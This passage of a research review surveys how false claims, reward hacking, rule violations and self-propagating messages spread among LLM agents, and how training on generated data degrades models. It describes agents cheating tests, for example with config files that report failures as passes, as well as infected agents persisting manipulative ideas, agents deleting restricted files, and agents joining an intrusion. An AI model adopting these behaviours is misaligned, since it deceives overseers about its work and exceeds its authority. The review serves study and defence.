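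The character that the prompt gave the agent also mattered. Agents described as credulous followed a single peer, while those described as hardened never adopted any claim. The separate effects of the claim, the source and the character, added together, accounted for 92% of the variation in Qwen's thresholds. Banerjee and Moghaddas conclude that all three work by changing how well the new claim fits what the agent already believes. Consistent with this, agents needed many more endorsements to adopt an ordinary temperature if the prompt had first mentioned a heat wave or a cold snap.

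This kind of spread has a threshold, unlike the epidemic model behind Jamshidi's reproduction number, in which each contact adds its own chance of infection. If an agent adopts a belief only when three neighbours hold it, a single neighbour cannot persuade it, however strongly that neighbour asserts the belief. The belief spreads when enough believers are connected to the same undecided agents, which is more likely in a clustered network, where an agent's neighbours are also neighbours of each other.

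The researchers tested this with 30 agents and a claim on the borderline between spreading and dying out. The claim reached 67% of the agents on average in a clustered network and 43% in a nearly random one with the same number of links. Individual runs varied widely, and the same borderline claim could spread through one group and die out in another.

Yu and colleagues found that, for most models, network layout made little difference to final acceptance of the false claim. The two results are compatible because all of Yu's agents could search the same web, so an article there reached everyone whatever the layout. Restricting which agents talk to each other is therefore unlikely to contain a false claim when they share a source of information.

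Banerjee and Moghaddas tested whether a belief fades once the pressure behind it stops. They measured a second curve, the probability that an agent keeps a belief it already holds. They then added agents that never change their minds, a few at a time, until the whole group held the belief, and removed them just as gradually. It took many of these agents to establish the belief, but the group still held it unanimously after the last one was removed.

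This happens because of the gap between the two curves. An undecided agent in a sceptical group sees few believers and does not adopt the belief. Once the whole group holds the belief, each agent sees that all its neighbours share it and almost never gives it up. The gap was widest for the least plausible claim, because such a claim needs the most support to get started but hardly any more than the others to survive.

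This makes an established belief harder to remove than to prevent, though the evidence has limits. The standard prompt told the agent that it tends to accept what enough trusted peers accept, so some of the peer pressure came from the instructions. Both models are small, and the claims were forecasts that no agent could check. Most importantly, the experiment removed the belief's promoters but never introduced evidence against it. In Yu's groups, removing the fabricator had no effect, while a direct notice cut acceptance by two thirds.

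### When exchanging reasons corrects mistakes

Agents can also talk each other out of errors, which is the main reason for letting them talk. In *Preventing Error Propagation in Multi-Agent AI through Runtime Monitoring*, Sakib and Das (2026) counted how many answers changed from wrong to right and how many changed from right to wrong. Two older models, Phi-3 14B and Gemma-2 9B, answered quiz questions separately, then each read the other's reasoning and answered again.

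| Subject | Questions | Phi-3: wrong to right | Phi-3: right to wrong | Gemma-2: wrong to right | Gemma-2: right to wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | 58 | 20 | 1 | 5 | 2 |
| Machine learning | 110 | 6 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| Networking | 98 | 11 | 3 | 5 | 6 |

The exchange helped the weaker model most. In cybersecurity, Phi-3's accuracy rose from 60% to 93% after it read the reasoning of Gemma-2, which had scored 88% on its own. In networking, Gemma-2 was the stronger model, and its accuracy fell slightly. A third model, which picked a final answer from the exchange, did no better in networking than Gemma-2's first answers. It corrected seven of them but replaced nine right answers with wrong ones.

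The counts are small, and the design can't separate the effect of the reasoning from that of seeing another answer or simply having a second try. Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Final Accuracy*, did separate them. Agents running on Qwen3-4B answered questions independently. The researchers kept those first answers fixed and varied what an agent saw before it revised its own. These are the results for medical exam questions on which one agent of a pair was right and the other wrong:

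| What the agent saw | Corrected its own wrong answer | Kept its own right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing new | 7% | 98% |
| The other agent's answer | 39% | 80% |
| The other agent's answer and reasoning | 80% | 42% |

Reading a partner's full reasoning, rather than only its answer, made agents much more willing to change their own answers but only slightly better at telling when they should. An agent that always copied its partner, or never did, would be right half the time on these questions. Agents that read the full reasoning were right 61% of the time, compared with 59% for those that saw only the answer. In three other subjects, agents that read the reasoning also corrected more wrong answers and changed more right answers to wrong ones than agents that saw only the answer.

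These figures help explain why exchange favoured the weaker model. Suppose that only the partner is right on a share *s* of the questions, and only the reader on a share *t*. If the reader corrects a share *C* of its mistakes and keeps a share *K* of its right answers, its net gain is about

*sC* − *t*(1 − *K*)

With *C* = 80% and *K* = 42%, the reader becomes less accurate overall if it is right and its partner wrong more than about 1.4 times as often as the reverse. A strong agent can therefore get worse by listening to a weak one, even though the same conversation improves the weak one.

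With a stricter procedure, in which the agent checked each outside claim against the problem before deciding, it kept a larger share of its right answers (67%) but corrected a smaller share of its wrong ones (57%). The average of the two rates was 62%, so the procedure made agents less likely to change their answers but not clearly better at judging when they should.

*Misinformation Propagation in Benign Multi-Agent Systems* (Becker, Wahle and colleagues, 2026) examined whether agents should discuss a question or just vote on it. One, two or all three agents in a group received a passage that supported a wrong answer, and none of the agents intended to deceive. With one misled agent, discussion was never significantly better than a majority vote among three agents that hadn't talked, and on moral questions it was worse by 7 to 12 percentage points. In a vote, the other two agents overruled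 the misled one, but in discussion it sometimes persuaded them.

With two or three misled agents, discussion often did better, by up to 24 points when it ended in a vote. A vote can't overrule a misled majority, but an agent in a discussion may still notice that something is wrong. This benefit appeared on all three types of task for two of the models and only in some cases for the third, Llama 3.3 70B. On commonsense questions, correct information spread more readily than false information. One agent with a correct passage gave the group 48% to 81% of the benefit of three such agents, whereas one misled agent did 25% to 28% of the damage of three.

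Becker's one-sentence warning that the passage might be unreliable recovered up to 18 points when agents voted, and did not significantly lower performance when the passage was true. Yu's general reminder to judge independently helped much less. This may be partly because the groups and models differed, but Becker's warning also pointed to the specific text to check.

### What turns correction into spread

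Discussion corrects errors when an agent has good grounds for the right answer and the others can recognise them. Both are less likely when the question is ambiguous. In Yu's experiments, Qwen agents accepted 98% of the false claims about commerce, where new products appear constantly, and 72% of those about mathematics. One Gemini agent that read about a "largest prime" rejected the idea because Euclid proved that there are infinitely many primes. But an agent may not use the grounds it has for doubt, and the Qwen agents accepted 82% of the impossible claims.

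Agents that share a weakness can all start out wrong, which leaves the correct answer out of the discussion. When both agents in Li and colleagues' study started out wrong, communication led to the right answer in only 0.3% to 2.6% of cases, usually less often than when an agent tried again without any message. Agents built on one model, or on models whose errors are as correlated as those of Kohli's judges, will all start out wrong more often than the size of their group suggests.

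A visible majority puts pressure on an agent without giving it more evidence. In Xu and colleagues' groups without roles, agents gave up about 37% of their right answers when they faced one opponent and 56% when they faced seven, after which the share levelled off. The scripted team was most persuasive with six members. When it had nine or more, agents made fewer errors than they had alone, perhaps because such a large, uniform consensus looked staged, though Xu and colleagues didn't test that explanation directly. Collecting answers before the agents see each other's, as in Becker's votes, at least preserves whatever independence they have.

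Finally, agents can't give repeated claims less weight if they have lost track of where the claims came from. In one of Yu and colleagues' groups, an agent on Claude Sonnet 5 first declined to accept a claim about a division called Project Bindweed because only one source mentioned it. By the next round, a second article had repeated the first article's opening sentence word for word. The agent said that "two independent sources" now confirmed the division, accepted the claim and published a third article. The same error can occur in a shared memory when a copy is counted as a second source.

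Tracing where claims come from offers only limited protection against a shared false belief. *When Truth Is Distributed* added three observers to its groups, and they traced the sources of claims. Groups with observers agreed on the deceiver's version less often, but mostly because they ended up undecided. The paper found that the observers could not reliably tell true evidence from false, so they made the groups more cautious without helping them recover the truth.

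## How bad conduct spreads from agent to agent

Agents can also pass on bad conduct without any of them holding a false belief about the facts. Suppose an agent has to write code that passes a set of tests, and its instructions forbid special treatment of the test inputs. Another agent breaks this rule, and the shared record lists its work as accepted. Every statement in the record is true. If the first agent concludes that special treatment is acceptable, it makes a normative error that nobody would find by checking the record for false statements.

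### Why knowing the rule is not enough

In *Behavior is Not Enough*, Muralidharan, Kwak and An (2026) distinguish two expectations behind a social norm, what others typically do and what one ought to do. They had agents on four small models play a game about contributing to a common pot, and asked each agent for both expectations every round. The agents came to agree more closely on what was typical than on what was acceptable. An agent can misjudge what is acceptable when it infers this from what is typical. *Reading the Room* (2026) describes a related mistake, in which agents new to a community imitate the quirks of individual members as well as the habits the community enforces.

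Agents usually know about the rules they break. In *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?*, Okamoto, Erol and Erol (2026) had 12 models advise on purchases for a company whose legal department had told them about an environmental regulation. Suppliers that met it cost nearly twice as much as the others. In 96% of 6,743 violations, the model mentioned the regulation and recommended a cheaper supplier anyway. Compliance also depended on what the models read about their peers. When the fine was small and an audit was unlikely, Grok 4.1 Fast complied 8% of the time, but this rose to 92% after it read that a peer had been fined. Reading that a peer had escaped an audit lowered compliance, though the drop was statistically significant in only two models.

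No experiment can settle whether a shortcut is acceptable, so agents' conduct has to be checked in other ways that don't depend on the group's own practice. Stated rules are the clearest check, but they have gaps. Agents can fill some of them by considering what the people they serve want. Someone who asks for working code, for example, doesn't want code that merely recognises the tests. An independent reviewer can judge cases that neither the rules nor those people's wishes settle, provided the review doesn't rely on the same signal that misled the agents. Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, found that most reviewing models let more cheating programs through when they could see that the programs had passed the tests.

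Norms can also change legitimately, whereas no number of database entries can change what an enzyme does. A team leader may really have decided to allow a shortcut, so the check has to establish who accepted the conduct and whether they had the authority to.

### One accepted cheat

The most extensive evidence comes from *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026). *Reward hacking* means earning a passing score by exploiting a flaw in the grading. Vaid ran 17 experiments and registered the design and predictions of each in advance. The experiments involved 20,111 agents, counting an agent again in every round it played. Five of the six main models came from OpenAI and the sixth was Claude Opus 5.5, but at least 80% of the agents ran on GPT-5.6 Luna.

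The tasks came from ImpossibleBench, where one of the visible tests expects a wrong answer, so correct code fails that test. The instructions prohibited special-casing the test inputs and told agents to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task as specified. Only 7% of agents cheated when working alone.

Vaid then put agents in teams of 4 or 16 with a shared file that showed the code each teammate had submitted in the previous round. The system labelled code "accepted" if it passed the visible tests. A third of the agents cheated in the first round, when the file was empty. Vaid traced this to a sentence in the team instructions which explained that passing code would be accepted. Lone agents that read the sentence cheated in 30 of 68 runs, while team agents that didn't read it cheated in 4 of 68.

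Among agents that saw an accepted cheat in the file, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. These were live teams, so the two groups could have differed in other ways, such as the problem they worked on. Vaid therefore also planted accepted cheats in the file and varied their number.

| Model | No accepted cheat | One | Three |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 44% | 96% | 100% |
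| GPT-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 17% | 58% | 68% |

A single example of cheating caused most of the spread. Claude Opus 5.5, however, never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 runs where it could see a cheat that had been accepted.

### Why rejecting the cheat gave little protection

Agents copied the same cheat far more often when Vaid labelled it "accepted" than when it was labelled "rejected", but most copied it even with the "rejected" label. Copying fell from 96% to 68% when Vaid added a line stating that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalised the cheater. In another experiment, an AI reviewer read the code and rejected all but one of 172 cheats, yet 34% of the agents that then saw the cheat in the record cheated too.

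Vaid considers two explanations, that agents take an accepted cheat as permission or that they simply learn from it a method that works. The effect of the labels supports the first explanation, and so does the sentence about acceptance, which led lone agents to cheat with no example to copy. The second would explain why agents copied rejected cheats, because rejected code still shows how to pass a test that every honest solution fails.

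Seeing a cheat could lead agents to copy it by showing them a method or by suggesting that cheating is permitted, but one result fits neither explanation well. When agents working alone saw a working cheat with no named author, cheating rose only from 4 to 12 runs in 60, and attributing the cheat to a teammate whose work had been accepted made no further difference. The experimenters had probably written that cheat, which may explain the small effect. In a later experiment, agents copied 11 of 84 cheats written by the experimenters and 48 of 84 written by other agents. Both permission and method probably contribute, and labeling a cheat "rejected" removes only the permission.

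Honest teammates could reduce cheating if they warned other agents early. When the cheat was unlabelled, a chat message naming the faulty test and the rule cut the number of cheaters from 54 to 18 of 84 agents. When the cheat had already been accepted in the record, 82% of agents cheated despite a warning. With one unlabelled cheater in the record, 61 of 80 agents cheated without a warning, 12 after one warning and 2 after two. The location of the message also mattered. An honest agent's note explaining why it had stopped made almost no difference when it appeared in the record above that agent's code.

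### New tasks and larger networks

Vaid then gave agents a second problem with an empty record to see whether the cheating carried over. Within one conversation, 70% of the agents that had seen an accepted cheat in their first record cheated again, compared with 32% of those whose first record had also been empty. The difference almost disappeared when a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes (39% against 32%). The notes in Liang and colleagues' experiments did more harm, perhaps because they contained general instructions that a later agent could apply directly. Vaid leaves open whether an accepted cheat in a shared memory would have a lasting effect.

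Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw the latest code of six neighbours. One planted agent cheated in every round, 64 planted agents submitted honest code, and no submission had a label. Cheating among the remaining agents rose from 11% in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later. When the honest agents posted warnings, cheating reached only 12%. Overall, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of those without one.

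Copying may not explain all of that gap. In a separate experiment, 14% of agents cheated after seeing six honest teammates fail, without seeing any example of cheating. The networks also worked on only two problems, and on one of them none of the 3,055 agents cheated, so the evidence that cheating spreads through a large network comes from a single programming problem.

### When a trick outlives the agent that brought it

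In Vaid's experiments, agents mostly saw a cheat for the problem they were working on. Hu and colleagues tested whether agents would carry a trick from one task to another. They trained small open models with a flawed grader until the models learned to cheat, for example by adding a configuration file that reports failed tests as passed. Other agents then saw programs these models had written for different tasks. After seeing five such programs, Claude Opus 4.7 cheated on 74% of new tasks, Claude Opus 5 on 16% and GPT-5.5 on 0.2%. But when GPT-5.5 had ten programs and could retry the tasks it had first failed, it cheated on 25% of those tasks. OpenAI's models did worse than Anthropic's in Vaid's experiments and better in Hu's, so neither ranking is likely to hold everywhere.

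Hu and colleagues also passed code along a chain of agents after the original cheater had left. They worked out when a small share of cheats should grow:

R = *k*θ / *u*

Here *k* is the number of earlier programs an agent sees, θ is the chance that it cheats when exactly one of them is a cheat, and *u* is the chance that it solves the task honestly when none is. The share of cheats grows if R is above 1. For an agent that sees five programs and solves every task, this happens when θ exceeds 20%. If the agent solves only half the tasks, the threshold falls to 10%, because only passing work gets through the filter and there are fewer honest programs to dilute the cheats. This is the 1/*k* rule from the experiments on false records, adjusted for that filter.

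Some chains of Gemini 3.1 Pro agents began with a cheat that ended the test program early with a signal of success. On hard tasks, cheating became more common along these chains. The comments defending the cheat also became more common and more persuasive from one agent to the next, so later agents received the cheat along with a reason to think it was legitimate.

### Ideas designed to spread

The cheats in these studies spread because they were useful. In *Mind Viruses*, Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026) studied ideas that come with an instruction to pass them on. Some promoted a belief, such as concern for whales, the moral status of AI, the dominance of one country or the dominance of AI over humans. Others told agents to take an action, such as leaving an advertisement for a cryptocurrency or deleting a user's files. The researchers had a language model write many versions of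 each message and kept revising the ones that spread best.

In a team of six coding agents, one agent received an idea in its instructions and could reach the others only through private messages. An agent counted as infected if its own memory file clearly advocated the idea at the end. Benign ideas spread in the models tested, while the idea of AI supremacy spread in Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek V3.2 and a Qwen model but not in Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 or GPT-5.4. Infected Gemini agents stopped coding and in some runs wrote scripts to keep the message in place. Ideas spread much less when the first agent could contact only one other agent.

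A second setting tested longer chains. Two agents met, exchanged messages and then lost everything except their files, and the newly infected agent then met a new one. Some ideas survived ten such meetings, while others kept spreading but changed in content. A message about American dominance became a remark about the agents' dependence on Linux, and one about AI rights stopped mentioning rights. The versions that lasted usually included an instruction to copy the text word for word.

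Messages that told agents to do something also spread more often when agents saved them in SOUL.md, a file whose text the system inserted into an agent's instructions at the start of every session. Agents that had saved the message there infected the next agent 55% of the time. The rate was only 17% for agents that had saved it elsewhere, mostly because they never brought it up.

A short warning about "patterns of thought that attempt to spread themselves" stopped the spread almost completely, even when the researchers tried to develop messages to overcome it. Some warned agents persuaded the infected agent to clean its files. Vaid's warnings were less reliable, perhaps because an accepted piece of code looks more like ordinary work than a request to copy a manifesto does. Having a task also protected agents, mainly by distracting them from passing the message on. On Moltbook, a real social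 network for AI agents, Papadopoulos and colleagues found several attempts at such messages, but none spread very successfully.

### What builds up in memory

An agent's memory can also make bad conduct look normal. In *MemEvoBench*, Xie, Guo and colleagues (2026) gave nine models memories that mixed sound advice with misleading advice. Some misleading memories described a violation, such as driving in the emergency lane at rush hour, as common practice. Others treated a user's one-time consent as permanent.

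Each test had three rounds, and the agent's answers went into its memory after each round. In half the conditions, a simulated user also praised risky shortcuts and complained about cautious answers. A judging model decided whether each response was unsafe. These are the average rates of unsafe responses for the nine models:

| Type of task | Biased feedback | Round 1 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
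| Advice | No | 76% | 75% |
| Advice | Yes | 76% | 86% |
| Work with tools | No | 76% | 84% |
| Work with tools | Yes | 75% | 90% |

The misleading memories clearly made advice less safe. In the first round, Gemini 2.5 Pro gave unsafe advice 27% of the time without a memory and 67% with one. For work with tools, however, two Qwen models were about as unsafe without a memory as with one, and their unsafe rates rose over the rounds either way. The later tasks were probably harder, so the rise from 76% to 84% isn't good evidence that mistakes built up in memory. The effect of feedback is better evidence, since by the third round it had added about 10 percentage points to the unsafe rate for advice and 6 for work with tools.

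Telling agents to be critical of retrieved memories lowered the first-round rate for advice from 76% to 56%, but hardly helped with tools. Xie and colleagues had more success letting agents search the web and correct their memories, which cut the rate for advice to 38%.

### Exposure, adoption and recovery

Bad conduct spreads only if an agent encounters it, adopts it and keeps it long enough to affect others. *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems* (Wu, Ying and colleagues, 2026) describes this as an epidemic with steps of exposure, adoption and recovery. If an affected agent passes its work to *d* others before it recovers, and each adopts the conduct with probability *q*, the agent spreads the conduct to *dq* others on average, which is the reproduction number. Bad conduct can therefore spread widely from one agent even if agents rarely start behaving badly on their own.

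Wu and colleagues wrote their account in response to a real incident. OpenAI agents with separate tasks had used an unauthorised message board during an intrusion into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The research groups METR and Redwood investigated and counted about 1,200 participants on the board and about 700 agents in the attack. These counts don't show how many agents adopted a plan because others had, and Wu and colleagues do not claim to know how the agents found the board.

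Their own experiments tested exposure and adoption separately. For exposure, they showed that two supposedly separate software containers could exchange data over a shared network. For adoption, they gave agents a record of harmful work that ended just before the harmful action and told them to continue it. Across four models, 40% to 95% of agents carried out the action, compared with 10% to 90% when asked directly and 0% to 5% when given ordinary tasks.

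| Part of the account | What Wu and colleagues measured | What remains a model |
|---|---|---|
| First bad act | Harm in 0% to 5% of 20 ordinary tasks per model | How often rare first acts occur in real use |
| Exposure | Data could pass between two containers | How often agents find and use such a path |
| Adoption | 40% to 95% carried out a planted plan | Whether they would pass it on |
| Recovery | Nothing | How many agents recover, and how fast |

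At an adoption rate of 55%, the reproduction number would exceed 1 if every agent that carried out the plan also passed it on and each affected agent reached at least two others. But Wu and colleagues planted every harmful plan and observed only one step of transmission. Agents that did no harm can't all be counted as recovered, because some ran out of time. Vaid followed conduct over several steps in networks, and *Mind Viruses* did so in message chains. Neither study estimated a recovery rate, although some agents in *Mind Viruses* recovered when a warned agent intervened.

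### How far the database comparison reaches

Two features of the protein databases apply well to agents. Agents copy conduct from similar earlier work, and the record doesn't show why that work got its label. In Vaid's file, "accepted" meant only that the code had passed the visible tests. With a note that the test was known to be faulty, copying fell from 86% to 44% for GPT-4.1, but only from 95% to 81% for GPT-5.6 Luna.

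Agents can be rewarded for copying bad work, which has no good equivalent in the databases. A wrong protein label doesn't help the program that copies it, but code that cheats can pass tests that honest code fails. Passing can also bring the cheating agent more work. Hu and colleagues had a coordinating agent assign each task to one of four coders based on their past code and test results. Several of the coordinating models chose the cheating coder more often than an honest version of the same model, although they did not themselves cheat. Such rewards could make agents copy bad work more often than good work, which sharply raised the long-run error level in the model of copying.

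The comparison with protein labels also leaves out precedent. Agents that had seen one accepted cheat were more willing to cheat on a new problem, whereas a wrong label on one protein doesn't make other wrong labels more acceptable. Even a correct decision can set a bad precedent. In *Correct Precedents Induce Policy Violations in On-Device LLM Agents*, Tian, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked agents to delete a series of old files, some of which the company had to keep for legal reasons. In some runs, the legal department had lifted the restriction on an earlier file, so deleting it was right. Across this and two similar tasks, all 13 models then became more likely to break the rules on a later item that was still restricted, though for two models the difference could be chance. In the worst case, violations rose from 5% to 53% of runs.

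This looks like a new error in a database, because the earlier decision was right. But while similarity between proteins is at least evidence of a shared function, similarity between two files is no evidence that the legal department has released the second one. Most of the models that Tian and colleagues questioned called the restricted item "allowed" just before releasing it. They had therefore misjudged what the rule required, unlike most of the agents in the purchasing study. Writing each item's current status beside it removed at least 87% of the effect.

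## What happens when models are trained on other models' outputs

When a model learns an error from another model's output, the error is stored in its weights, where nobody can attach a status note for agents to read, as they can with a file. Developers can remove the bad example from their training data, but that doesn't change the model until they retrain it. In the meantime, the error reaches every agent that runs on the model, including agents with empty memories.

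Developers train models on generated text because it costs less than paying people to write, and because new human text is running short. The outputs of those models may then end up in the training data of later models, which creates a loop like the one in the protein databases.

### Losing the rare cases first

*AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024) is the best-known account of what this loop can do. It describes *model collapse*, in which a series of models first loses the rare cases in the original data. Later models produce less and less variety, and their outputs bear little resemblance to that data.

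Models trained on other models' outputs can lose rare content even if every model learns perfectly. Suppose each model reproduces the exact frequencies in its training data, and the next one trains on 1,000 samples of its output. An item that makes up 0.1% of the original data has a 37% chance of being absent from the first sample. Once it is absent, it can't return, because no later model is trained on it. Over enough generations, common items also disappear by chance, until the models produce only one item. Real models add errors because they can't represent the data exactly and training doesn't find the best fit.

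Shumailov and colleagues tested this with OPT-125m, a small language model from Meta. They trained it on Wikipedia text, had it continue each passage, and trained the next model on the continuations. They measured *perplexity*, which is roughly the number of words a model's prediction is split between at each point in real text, so lower is better. The first model scored 34. Later models trained only on generated text scored 20 to 28 points worse, but the decline was minor when each generation's data included a random 10% of the original. The later models mostly wrote text that the first model would have rated as likely, along with some that it would never have produced.

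Generating text by searching for likely continuations probably made the loss worse, because the search skipped unusual ones. The repeated labels from DeepECTransformer may have a similar cause.

### Replacing the data or adding to it

In that experiment, each generation's output replaced most or all of the earlier data. Developers more often add new data to what they already have. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, compared the two practices by training series of small language models on simple children's stories. Predictions got worse from one generation to the next when generated stories replaced the old ones, and stayed as good or improved when the researchers kept everything. (GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had written the original stories, so even the "real" data came from models.)

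A model that generates molecular structures showed much the same contrast. But with a model that generates faces, the error kept rising even when the data accumulated, though much more slowly, and details such as glasses disappeared.

The mathematics is easiest to follow in linear regression. Suppose a label *y* depends on *d* inputs *x* through unknown coefficients *w*, plus random noise with variance σ²:

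*y* = *x* · *w* + noise

The first model estimates *w* from *T* real examples. It then produces new labels for the same inputs, with fresh noise of the same size, and the second model learns from those. If each generation's labels replace the previous ones, the expected squared error after *n* generations is

σ²*d* / (*T* − *d* − 1) × *n*

If the labels accumulate, it is

σ²*d* / (*T* − *d* − 1) × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/*n*²)

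The fraction in both formulas is the first model's error. With replacement, every generation adds that amount again. With accumulation, the labels added in generation *i* make up only 1/*i* of the training data, so their noise moves the estimate 1/*i* as far and adds 1/*i*² as much squared error. The sum in brackets never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64.

The table gives the error as a multiple of the first model's. The third column is for a dataset that grows as fast as the accumulated one but contains only the latest model's output. The last column is for real labels added at the same rate.

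| Generation | Replace | Replace with a growing dataset | Accumulate | Add real labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 10 | 2.9 | 1.55 | 0.10 |
| 100 | 100 | 5.2 | 1.63 | 0.01 |

A larger dataset therefore slows the growth of the error, but the growth stops only if the old data is kept. Gerstgrasser and colleagues found the same with language models, which still got worse when the dataset grew but included only new output.

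### Why a bounded error can still be large

The limit is 1.64 times the first model's error, which may already be large. With 100 inputs, 201 examples and a noise variance of 1, the first model's squared error is also 1. Accumulation also wastes the added data, since after ten generations the error is more than 15 times what it would have been with the same number of real labels.

Whether this counts as collapse depends on the definition. Gerstgrasser and colleagues define collapse as error that grows without limit. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) defines it as error significantly larger than the same amount of natural data would produce, and by that standard the accumulating models in the table do collapse. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) also notes that accumulating generated data leaves the final model worse than one trained only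 on real data.

The result also depends on noise that is as likely to push a label up as down. Suppose instead that every generation's labels are also shifted by the same amount *b* in the same direction. Under accumulation, the estimate is then off by

*b* × (1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/*n*)

This sum has no upper limit. The shift is 1.9*b* after ten generations and 4.2*b* after a hundred, compared with 9*b* and 99*b* under replacement. Accumulation slows the growth of a systematic error but does not stop it. Similarly, an unchecked store in the copying model keeps getting worse as it grows.

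Protein databases are an example, because they keep nearly everything. The early entries that Schnoes and colleagues found almost free of errors stayed in place as wrong ones arrived, but the early labels would be a shrinking minority of the training data for a program that used all the entries. Keeping old data protects against forgetting, but it doesn't help a model determine which of two conflicting labels is right.

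### Where the dispute stands in 2026

Few researchers now doubt that models deteriorate if each one trains only on the previous one's output, but they disagree about how much real data prevents this. *Quantifying Error Propagation and Model Collapse in Diffusion Models* (2026) finds that diffusion models, the type behind many image generators, stay stable when 90% of each generation's data is fresh and real. *Preventing Model Collapse* (2026) argues that small, fixed shares of human data are not enough, and that more is needed than earlier work implied. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) warns that even a small share of generated data can cause collapse. *Recursively Trained Diffusion Models* (2026) cites some settings in which generated data did harm and others in which it helped.

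Many of these findings are compatible because they come from different settings. According to *Screening Collapse under Recursive Synthetic Data* (2026), the outcome depends on how good the first model is, how much real data remains and how the dataset grows, and even accumulating data prevents collapse only under certain mathematical conditions. Researchers also use "collapse" in different senses. Gerstgrasser and colleagues counted at least four, including a loss of variety and the amplification of earlier models' quirks.

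The evidence on factual errors is rather indirect on both sides. *SynthSentry* (2026) describes fluency and factual accuracy diverging in language models trained on generated text. Shumailov's and Gerstgrasser's teams both measured how well a model predicts text, which a model can do well while getting names and dates wrong. Their language models also had at most 125 million parameters, far fewer than commercial models now have. Most importantly, developers usually filter generated data before training on it, and neither team did.

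### Letting a verifier choose the data

Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Model Collapse*, asked how good such a filter has to be. Let *p* be the share of generated examples that are wrong. A verifier keeps a share φ of the right examples and a share ψ of the wrong ones. In an idealised problem with two categories and unlimited data, a model trained on what the verifier keeps becomes perfectly accurate if *p* is below

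*p*\* = 1 / (1 + ψ/φ)

and gets everything wrong if *p* is above it. At the threshold, exactly half of the kept examples are wrong, so the model learns whatever the majority of its examples teach. Without a verifier the threshold is 50%. A verifier that keeps 90% of the right examples and 30% of the wrong ones raises it to 75%, so a verifier can be useful without being very good.

Real data can meet this condition on average and still mislead. If 20% of all labels are wrong but 90% are wrong in one enzyme family, a model could well learn the wrong function for that family.

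Feng and colleagues also trained a model to calculate the eigenvalues of small matrices. It got 20% of the problems right. When it listed 50 candidate answers, a correct one was among them 60% of the time, but the model ranked a correct one first only 19% of the time. A new model trained on ten million of its unfiltered answers did worse than the original. Filtering the answers with a perfect verifier nearly doubled accuracy, and a verifier that let through about half of the wrong answers was still enough for the new model to match the original.

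A better model isn't necessarily a better verifier. Feng and colleagues used Llama 3 to select from news summaries that Llama 2 had written. Llama 3 wrote better summaries than Llama 2, but its selections were about as useful as random ones. Llama 2's selections from its own summaries were more useful, perhaps because it favoured examples that were easy to learn.

Zhou, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *The Verifier is the Curriculum*, measured more directly how much a verifier's mistakes harm training. They had a small Qwen model write solutions to programming problems and used hidden tests to identify the correct ones. They then trained new models on sets of 1,300 solutions, varying how many of the 1,300 were correct and including the same human-supplied examples each time.

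| Share of solutions that were right | Improvement on new problems |
|---|---|
| 100% | 7.4 percentage points |
| 75% | 5.4 |
| 50% | 3.6 |
| 25% | 1.9 |

The improvement was roughly proportional to the share of right solutions, with no sudden threshold, as if the wrong ones neither helped nor hurt. One likely reason is that programs fail in many different ways, so the wrong solutions didn't all train the model to make the same mistake.

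When the verifier discarded three quarters of the correct solutions to each problem but the training set stayed the same size, the result hardly changed. It fell by 1.6 points when wrong solutions made up a quarter of the set. Developers who can generate plenty of solutions should therefore prefer a strict verifier.

In a second experiment, a larger Qwen model wrote video games. A weak test, which only opened the project, passed 887 of 888 games, but only 73 of them started without errors. Training on games that had passed the weak test brought no improvement, while three rounds of training with the strict test raised the share of new games that started without errors from 9% to 42%.

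### When the verifier has a blind spot

In *reinforcement learning*, a model attempts a task many times and training makes the attempts that a verifier rewards more likely. Training can therefore teach the model to exploit the verifier's mistakes. Random mistakes are fairly harmless. *Rate or Fate?* shows mathematically that they only slow learning as long as the verifier is more likely to accept a right answer than a wrong one. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) reversed the test results for a random 20% of groups of coding attempts, and the trained model scored within about one percentage point of normal training, though the uncertainty was wider than one point. But they drew the errors afresh each time, so the verifier had no consistent weakness for the model to exploit. In a single run where a small language model judged the code instead, the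 best score fell from 0.90 to 0.70.

In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) tested verifiers with consistent weaknesses on an arithmetic task. One verifier accepted any answer that contained the word "Certainly". The model learned to start with that word, kept doing mostly sound arithmetic, and stopped improving too early. Another accepted any answer that contained "python". The model learned to write Python-like code and make up its output, and its accuracy fell to nearly zero.

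The verifier's initial error rate didn't predict the damage. A verifier that accepted near misses on only one side of the right answer did more damage than one that accepted them on both sides, even though it accepted fewer wrong answers at the start. One-sided errors probably pushed the model steadily in one direction, like the shift *b* in the regression example.

Repeated filtering has a similar effect. *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (Yi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) proved for linear regression that a model repeatedly retrained on output filtered by a verifier ends up with the verifier's estimate. The model improves at first because the filter removes random noise. If the verifier is slightly wrong, the improvement later stops or reverses. A stricter verifier only gets the model to the same estimate sooner.

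They found a similar pattern in a model that draws handwritten digits. It started with 500 real images, and 40 rounds of retraining on outputs filtered by a verifier brought it close to the quality of a model trained on 60,000 real images. But the verifier had itself learned from 60,000 real images, so the improvement depended on data from outside the retraining loop. With weaker verifiers, progress stopped early or the images got worse.

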